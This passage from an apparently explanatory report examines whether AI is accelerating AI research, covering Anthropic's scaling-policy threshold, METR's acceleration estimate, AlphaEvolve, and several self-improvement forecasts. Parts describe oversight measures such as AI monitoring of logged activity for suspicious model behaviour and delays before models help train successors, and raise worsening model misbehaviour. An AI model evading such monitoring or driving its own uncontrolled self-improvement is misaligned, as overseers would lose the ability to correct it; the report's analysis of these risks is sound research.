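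The 80% includes code Claude wrote by following exact instructions as well as code it worked out for itself, which helps explain how Claude could write most of the code while leading only about a quarter of the research. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer and large gains in staff surveys, but neither directly measures how fast its models improve.

### The futures Anthropic describes

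*When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic essay that most of these coding figures come from, also explains the company's ranking of the three futures introduced earlier. Progress could stall if scaling can't produce good research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving.

Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which people still set the direction, and an organisation of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or more. It argues that this could happen even if Claude does not acquire good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People who spend their time on direction could therefore each steer far more work than before. This is plausible, but people would have to choose well among many more options, and Anthropic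 admits that its staff already have more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

If AI systems came to build their own successors, available computing power would determine the pace, and people would move into checking and oversight. Anthropic is least certain about what would happen to alignment. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might worsen with each generation.

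### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Automation could speed up a company's research so much that it reaches other dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, one of the two ways to meet the threshold is for Claude to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, which would go well beyond the forecast.

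The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- The baseline is the faster of two rates: what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
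- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, a laboratory ordinarily uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give an effective scale-up of

3 × 3 = 9

in one year, and 9 × 9 = 81 in two. At double the rate, the laboratory would achieve the 81-fold increase in a single year. If its computing power still only tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That equals three ordinary years of algorithmic progress, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. AI would then have to triple the pace of algorithmic research in order to double the pace overall. The test is therefore much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done, and Anthropic warns against confusing the two.

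Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for AI research among the changes to the policy since the previous risk report, so comparisons with Anthropic's earlier statements about the threshold need some care.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

Anthropic's stated position changed between August and November 2026. The filings in the table are part of the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as its second author, quotes them at length. *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (Playtech), a Romanian news article relaying a Gizmodo report, gives the same account of the change.

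| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of two, and current models have not met the threshold |
| 1 September | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model is well below the company's human researchers, and its effect on the pace follows existing trends |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
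| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two positions are compatible, as Zinner points out. The system card concerns one model, while the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research, and the policy explicitly allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. That rule makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waited for proof would tighten its safeguards too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the 2 November filing that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only after it had happened.

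The speed-up reading of the forecast requires AI to have measurably quickened progress, so an expectation alone does not fulfil it. METR, which had access to a private version of the August risk report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the disagreement is mainly about what caused the acceleration and whether it would last.

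Opinions outside the two organisations also differ. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes Anthropic's decision that its newest model does not trigger the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had reported that METR's testing was consistent with a low risk from automated research. That judgement concerned danger, and a model can speed up research a lot while posing little danger by itself.

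Anthropic has not yet fully explained its determination. On 5 November its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a company report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of its progress and its position under the policy, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic stated its position under the policy in the prospectus five days later, but the promised report does not appear to have come out by the end of November. Anthropic has not told investors which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

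Such a statement is serious in a prospectus, because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors. But the wording does not make the forecast behind it easier to check. Anthropic also had incentives in both directions, since crossing the line brings heavier safety obligations but suggests to investors that better products will arrive sooner.

### New limits on the loop

Now that it has met the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in its AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. Anthropic separately recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

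On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that pretraining will start in January instead of November so that the company can improve its security and alignment work. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

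Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, reports that when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model in research on future models. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

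In the earlier example, the rule puts a pause between training model B and letting B help with model C. A two-week pause would slow Anthropic only a little, but the longer wait could slow it much more. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every month or two. At that rate, the longer wait would often mean that Anthropic had trained a better model before it could use the previous one for research. Researchers could still use older models in the meantime, so the loop would continue with less capable models.

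Amodei has called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any AI company. Anthropic is therefore aiming, at least for now, for what the forecast describes, in which AI does much of the research and people direct it.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The system searches for better programs by trial and error, with a language model proposing the trials. An engineer first supplies a working program and marks the parts that may change. The engineer also writes an automatic test that gives every candidate a score, for example by timing how long it takes to run. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

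1. It selects earlier programs from a database and places them in a prompt, together with their scores.
2. A Gemini model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code.
3. The automatic test runs each new program and scores it.
4. The database keeps the best programs, along with some that take a different approach, and these become the starting material for the next round.

The variety in the database matters because a search that always builds on the best program so far can get stuck. A slower program may contain an idea that becomes useful after another change. The search improves only the program and leaves the Gemini model's weights unchanged. AlphaEvolve becomes part of the loop when Google uses the improved program to train or run a later Gemini.

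Google has used its AI system AlphaEvolve to speed up the matrix multiplications that take up much of a neural network's training. A chip has to split large multiplications into tiles that fit in its fast memory, and the tile size affects the speed. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing that size. Google DeepMind reported that the rule made the relevant kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

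AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres, and it simplified a circuit in one of the company's AI chips. It sped up an implementation of attention, one of the main operations in a Transformer, by as much as 32.5%. Google DeepMind described the gains to its own models as moderate and said the feedback loop took months.

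The 1% figure is a clearer measure of the AI's contribution than Anthropic's much larger numbers, because engineers can run the same calculation with the old rule and the new one and compare the results. The automation index records who led the work but not what it achieved. However, a faster kernel only speeds up a known training method. It does not show that Gemini can invent a better one, and people still chose the problem and wrote the test.

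### Google's statements and safety framework

Google was early to publish the share of its code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google and that engineers then reviewed it. By April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. These figures are much older than Anthropic's 80%, and the share has very probably risen since. They also cover all of Google, including its maps, email and advertising software, so they are little guide to how its AI researchers work.

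At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop the laboratories were working on could close without a person in it. He thought coding and mathematics would be easier to automate because a computer can check the results, but that models still could not come up with the right question or hypothesis. His doubt is compatible with the forecast, which does not require the loop to close without a person.

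By September, Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's products for AI developers, went further. He said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. He gave no measurement, and "early signs" could describe anything from AlphaEvolve to routine use of coding agents. Neither he nor Hassabis gave a date for an automated researcher, while OpenAI has a target of March 2028.

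The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats AI research as a possible source of severe risk and defines two relevant capability levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The acceleration level is close to the forecast's speed-up reading. The automation level requires more than the whole-project reading, because a team also decides what to work on.

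In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that the model had reached neither level. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November 2026, and Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an outside index of coding agents. Coding skill alone would not put a model at either level, but with these newer models available, the year-old finding is weak evidence of what Google's researchers can now delegate.

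### How much each company discloses

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely patchy, voluntary disclosures by the laboratories. Disclosure has improved at Anthropic and OpenAI since then, but the two companies don't publish their figures under a common standard, so nobody can compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays.

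Anthropic has opened itself to the most outside scrutiny. METR spent 11 weeks with its internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR did not have unrestricted access but received much more than it had expected. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. The second concern is reasonable if acceleration is dangerous, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

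OpenAI publishes more than Anthropic about how its researchers use agents day to day, including how often people step in. Google DeepMind has given the most precise account of one AI contribution to a later model's training, but its public figures don't show how much of its research Gemini now does.

If the question is whether AI does useful work on its successors, all three companies qualify. If it is whether AI speeds up progress, Anthropic has the strongest case, because an outside group has examined its data and found that progress is faster. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is real but far too small to show that Google's models as a whole are improving faster.

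Neither company has shown that its AI can take an important research question from design to finding, as the whole-project reading requires. Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research by doing thousands of separate tasks without ever doing this. McCandlish himself relayed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AlphaEvolve doesn't meet the requirement either, because it starts only after an engineer has turned the question into something that can be scored.

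## What outside forecasters and sceptics expect

Published predictions of when automated AI research or general AI will arrive range from 2027 to about 2050. Most of them concern AI more capable than this report's question requires. Sceptics of the earliest dates generally accept that AI already helps with AI research, but doubt that it will soon finish long tasks reliably without help, or that its contributions will lead to runaway self-improvement.

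### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. At the end of that year, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the mathematics behind the scenario and delayed the predicted date for full automation of coding by three to five years. The model and its updates forecast four main milestones.

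| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work |
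| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An automated coder could still fail the whole-project reading of the forecast, because it might write perfect code for a pointless experiment. A superhuman AI researcher would easily have the ability that reading requires, but its definition compares AI alone with people alone, so a company that had one might still get the best results by using AI and people together.

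The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need and when the leading company will have that much. The first version relied on METR's measurements of task length, extending the trend until AI could handle tasks long enough for it to replace software engineers. But nobody knows how long those tasks would have to be, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will steepen, and different assumptions about this can greatly change the predicted date.

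In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more methods, based on coding uplift and revenue. The uplift method starts from how much faster AI makes a company's programmers. Since an uplift of 1 means no help at all, the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

uplift after t months = 1 + (present uplift − 1) × 2^(t/d),

where d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

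The forecast date depends heavily on figures that are hard to measure. A doubling time of 3.5 months moves it to November 2027. If present uplift is only 1.2, a five-month doubling time gives May 2029, just before the forecast period ends. Both changes are within the range of the evidence. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own coding uplift at about 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

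The revenue method compares the leading developer's annual revenue with its score on the capabilities index. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is roughly how much the score rises in a year. The forecasters guess what the company's annual revenue would be when it first had an automated coder, then use this trend to estimate the date. Revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

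Each forecaster weights the three methods, and uplift gets the most weight. The model then simulates a feedback loop in which AI adds research labour and, as it improves, research judgement. This makes effective compute grow faster, which produces better AI. How soon superintelligence follows the automated coder depends especially on how much research judgement models gain from additional training compute.

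In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the data behind the task-length method. METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and biased. Relying more on uplift avoids some of these problems, but uplift estimates depend partly on what programmers believe about their own productivity.

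The group's record is mixed. The newsletter Second Thoughts published the criticism that, by the group's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted. The group's overall score of 65% came mostly from benchmarks and data-centre construction. A reply defending the scenario pointed out that the laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is evidence of demand for AI, but uplift is a more direct measure of the scenario's most important claim, that AI would speed up AI research.

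### The November revision

In August, the group forecast only slightly earlier dates than it had in April. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was around 2030.

On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger change. All six authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

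Their main reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (the central estimate was 1.9 times), with AI perhaps responsible for 80% of the increase. From this the group inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

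The update compares several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
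| Use a simple model of a software-driven takeoff by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use the same estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and an error in it would shift their dates together. The dates are also medians or central results, which leave plenty of room for later arrival. The blog therandomarchivist, in *2027*, reports that the straight-line method gave a 65% chance by the end of 2027, leaving a 35% chance of a later date.

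The February 2027 result deserves the least weight. The group got it by discarding every simulated future that did not match the 1.7-fold speedup, which in Kokotajlo's version was more than 96% of them. The remaining futures were unusual results from a model that had just failed an important test. Lifland and colleagues investigated the failure but could not reach a strong conclusion about its cause. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the predicted dates moved later.

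The surprise may also be smaller than it appears at 1.7, because METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speedup of 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

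The condition about a slowdown also matters in practice, because Anthropic has already put off training its next model until January and delays using new frontier models in research. If the laboratories slow down further, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive after 2027, and that would not show that the group had misjudged the technology.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the field closely, puts the odds a little lower. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a chance somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the recent shift towards earlier dates is in the right direction, and that people should have made much of that shift months ago, given what the laboratories were already saying. He worries that some are now overreacting.

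### Jack Clark's forecasts

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 30% chance by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involvement (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*). That would be full recursive self-improvement, which this report's question does not require. Clark knows more than outsiders about Anthropic's progress, but he also has more to gain if people believe it is fast.

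Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, starts by arguing that most AI research is ordinary engineering. He points out that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, would take a person a few hours, and that tasks of this length are within reach of current models. He supports this with benchmarks, including an Anthropic test in which a model must make a small language model train faster. The average speedup on that test rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times.

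The weakest part of this case is the inference that AI able to do many short tasks could also build a whole successor. Clark acknowledged that AI had not produced anything comparable to the Transformer. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI can improve another model through further training, the best systems scored about half as well as people. Routine engineering might bring progress with few great ideas, but someone still has to decide which routine work to do.

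In October, Clark moved his favoured date from 2028 to 2027. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quotes him as thinking it "more likely we'll see full RSI (recursive self-improvement) become possible in 2027". His two main reasons were TasteVal, a new test of research judgement from P-Zero Research, and recent AI results in mathematics that looked creative.

In TasteVal, a model proposes experiments on a defined problem in AI development. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them and returns the results for the model to interpret. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports that the best models' efficiency in using experiment compute had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.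 The models did not have to choose a problem worth studying or train a successor, so the test supports only part of Clark's conclusion.

The revision may also be smaller than the headlines suggested. If Clark's May forecast of 30% by 2027 covered the whole of that year, it left another 30 percentage points for 2028 alone, so the two periods were equally likely and a shift of a few points would have put 2027 ahead. Clark gave no new probability in his October statement, and AI could make full self-improvement "possible" without a laboratory letting it happen.

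### Extrapolating Anthropic's automation index

A forecast based on Anthropic's automation index depends on the choice of curve. The share of AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Taking February as 1%, that is a rise of 25 points in six months, or about 4.2 points a month. If the share keeps rising in a straight line, it would reach 50% in another 5.8 months, around February 2027.

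A straight line eventually passes 100%, which a share cannot do. A logistic curve avoids this. It is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the quantity

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share, rises by the same amount every month. It equals −4.60 at 1%, −1.05 at 26% and 0 at 50%. It therefore rose by 3.55 between February and August, or 0.59 a month, and needs another 1.05 to reach 50%. That takes about 1.8 months, which gives a date around October 2026.

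| Month | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1% | 1% |
| May 2026 | 13.5% | 6% |
| August 2026 | 26% | 26% |
| November 2026 | 38.5% | 67% |
| February 2027 | 51% | 92% |

Both curves pass exactly through the February and August figures because each has two adjustable parameters: starting value and slope for the straight line, and midpoint and steepness for the logistic curve, whose ceiling is fixed. That leaves no data to test either curve. A November 2026 figure close to 67% would count strongly against the straight line, while one close to 38% would count against the logistic curve.

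The ceiling is also an assumption. If Claude could never lead more than 40% of the work because the rest needed human judgement, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 40% would fit both figures exactly too, and the index would never reach 50%. The starting point is also uncertain, because Anthropic reported only "less than 1%" for February. If the true figure was 0.5%, the ordinary logistic curve would have reached 50% about a week earlier, while the straight line would hardly change.

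Lifland and colleagues make a fuller extrapolation, using Anthropic's graph of all the automation levels, and reach late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The step from "Claude leads" to that milestone adds another uncertainty, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The 26% figure does not measure whether that supervision is declining, or how fast.

### Naam's evidence from real research tasks

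Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science-fiction writer, thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside a laboratory. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's September post on its own research. He notes in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. July's result was close to the average for the first seven months of 2026, which suggested little or no improvement.

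He compares this with Epoch AI's rule of thumb that METR's time horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the capabilities index. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about four hours, 16 times as long as OpenAI's real research tasks. The *AI 2027* scenario had predicted about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times as long as OpenAI's tasks.

New data in November changed the details of Naam's argument but not his conclusion. His paper *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses an updated OpenAI series and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. It puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure favours the models, since Naam adjusted it upwards for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the tools. He had earlier found no growth in OpenAI's horizon, but he now says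 it grew between June and October, though far more slowly than the forecasts.

These charts are strong evidence against treating a 16-hour benchmark result as a prediction of how AI will perform in a working laboratory. Real assignments are vague, depend on unfamiliar code and often have no automatic test. Naam's figures also come from the companies, which have little reason to make their models look worse.

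They weaken the forecast less, because they measure success without human intervention. If an agent does two days of work and a researcher corrects it twice, the agent fails Naam's test but still saves the researcher most of two days. This counts under the useful-work reading, and it might count under the whole-project reading if the researcher supervised and did not do the essential thinking.

The slow growth may also understate how much the models improved, if researchers handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents. OpenAI could check this by giving older and newer models the same sample of real tasks.

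The rate of growth matters more than the present gap. If OpenAI's 16-minute horizon doubled every four months, roughly the pace on METR's benchmark, it would double eight times in the 32 months from October 2026 to June 2029. It would then be 16 × 2⁸ = 4,096 minutes, or about 68 hours, and AI could reliably do nearly two working weeks of research unaided. If the horizon doubled only once a year, it would reach about 100 minutes, and people would still have to step in during most tasks that take a morning.

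Naam has a second argument, about the loop itself. He estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In a simplified version, suppose each unit of progress makes AI a better research assistant and so adds a further 0.1 to 0.2 units. Those gains add smaller ones in turn, and the total comes to

1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11 or 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

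The series levels off, so there is no explosion, but progress is still 11% to 25% greater than it would have been without the feedback. That would satisfy a modest version of the speed-up reading if anyone could measure it. Naam expects extremely rapid progress and thinks autonomous self-improvement will arrive at some point, but he doubts it will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

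### Objections to the benchmark and to language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, objects to the success rate used in METR's best-known graph. Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, which meant it had a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that this does not measure reliable performance, that the horizon at 80% is much shorter, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He adds that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years, so even a perfect score on tasks of a day or two would not show that a model could do their job.

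Whether 50% is too low depends on how easily a person can spot a failure. Suppose a task takes a researcher 16 hours and an agent succeeds on half its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent will need two on average. If the researcher can check each attempt in half an hour, they spend one hour instead of 16. If each check takes eight hours, they save no time. Marcus's objection is therefore weak for speeding up code, which a test can check in minutes, but strong for interpreting an ambiguous experiment.

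Marcus also attributes much of the recent improvement to symbolic tools around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checks, rather than to larger models alone. This explanation may matter for the future of scaling, but it does not count against the forecast, which covers agents together with their tools.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Even if he is right, the forecast could still come true. A model well short of human intelligence can debug a training run, and it could even help researchers find the different kind of system LeCun thinks they need.

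Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was still about a decade away. He too meant a much broader ability than the forecast requires. If AI agents improve gradually over that decade, they would have plenty of time to become good research assistants by 2029.

### What the expert panel and Metaculus asked

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100 and, assuming AGI arrived by then, a median year of 2050. The median year for superforecasters,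 people with an unusually good record of prediction, was 2047.

Combining the experts' two medians implies roughly a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel is more sceptical about AGI by that date than the headline suggests.

The panel's view is still compatible with the forecast, because AGI on the institute's definition isn't reached until AI can master even the occupation that is hardest for it. Suppose that in 2029 AI agents carry machine-learning projects from design to result while people choose the questions. All three readings of the forecast could then be true, but if the same agents could not outperform a very good judge, teacher or sales manager, the panel would be right that AGI had not arrived. The forecast also allows people to make up for what the models lack, while the institute's definition does not.

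Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users, had much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its combined forecast was that the first "weakly general" AI system would be "devised, tested, and publicly announced" in August 2028, and the first general AI system in October 2032. The weaker standard requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a form of the Turing test and learn an old video game. The stronger one includes assembling a model car, so progress in robotics could decide the date even if AI research were already largely automated.

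Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from the definitions. None of the three questions is about whether AI helps to build its successor. The Metaculus dates mildly support the forecast, since they suggest that Metaculus users expect AI to have broad abilities fairly soon, but neither they nor the panel's date can settle it.

### Who has changed their mind since November

Most of the known forecast changes since METR's report have been towards earlier dates. Besides Lifland, Zvi Mowshowitz lists Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now thinks very rapid progress is close and wants a pause. Not everyone who changed their forecast had been a sceptic. Mowshowitz had already expected acceleration and made only minor changes.

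Naam is still sceptical. In his November essay, he accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but says much of this came from catching up with its rivals, and he criticises the company for redacting METR's best evidence. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, describes similar doubts among laboratory staff. David Holtz of OpenAI and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, were sceptical of METR's results. Critics object that outsiders cannot check the evidence and that spending on computing power is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

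The statements by Marcus, LeCun and Karpathy, and the figures from the expert panel and Metaculus, all predate METR's report, so they should not count as rejections of it.

METR's report cannot resolve the disagreement over whether AI research is enough like mathematics for AI to improve at it as quickly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes Patel's argument that it is. He says AI went very quickly from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems, and could make the same leap in AI research by persistently trying a huge number of simple ideas. Naam also expects superhuman AI in formal mathematics, where a computer can check each proof almost perfectly, but doubts that this will carry over to fields without such checks. Only some AI research is that easy to check. A program can measure within minutes whether a kernel runs faster, but a laboratory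 may need weeks of computing to learn whether a new training method works at full scale.

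## Whether AI has made a laboratory's progress faster

AI has probably made Anthropic's progress faster. The best evidence is an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Outsiders can check only part of the case because of Anthropic's redactions. The assessment does not cover OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

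### What METR examined

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

According to a summary quoted by thezvi, METR had access to test scores for internal models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, and data on training compute, staff numbers, code output, staff surveys and spending on agents. METR also saw internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

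Three models that Anthropic had not released were especially useful. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and according to 80,000 Hours they were better than anything the public had seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models. METR relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

### How a capabilities index is built

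METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index is needed because no single benchmark can usefully compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can no longer measure their improvement, and researchers move on to a harder one.

Epoch AI's index connects the tests with a method from educational statistics. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

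score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and values of s that together come closest to all the known scores.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one 150, and s is 0.1 for both. These numbers are invented.

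| Model's capability | Expected score, easy benchmark | Expected score, hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |

The second model gains 22 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one, but the index records a single gain of 20. Even if hardly anyone had tested a third model on the easy benchmark, its score on the hard one would place it on the same scale.

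The index has no natural unit. Doubling every capability and difficulty score would not affect a comparison of growth rates, because both rates would double. But if the method made a step between two strong models look larger than an equally important step between two weak ones, steady progress would look like acceleration. The result therefore depends partly on what the analysts assume about how task difficulty is distributed.

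### How METR arrived at 1.9

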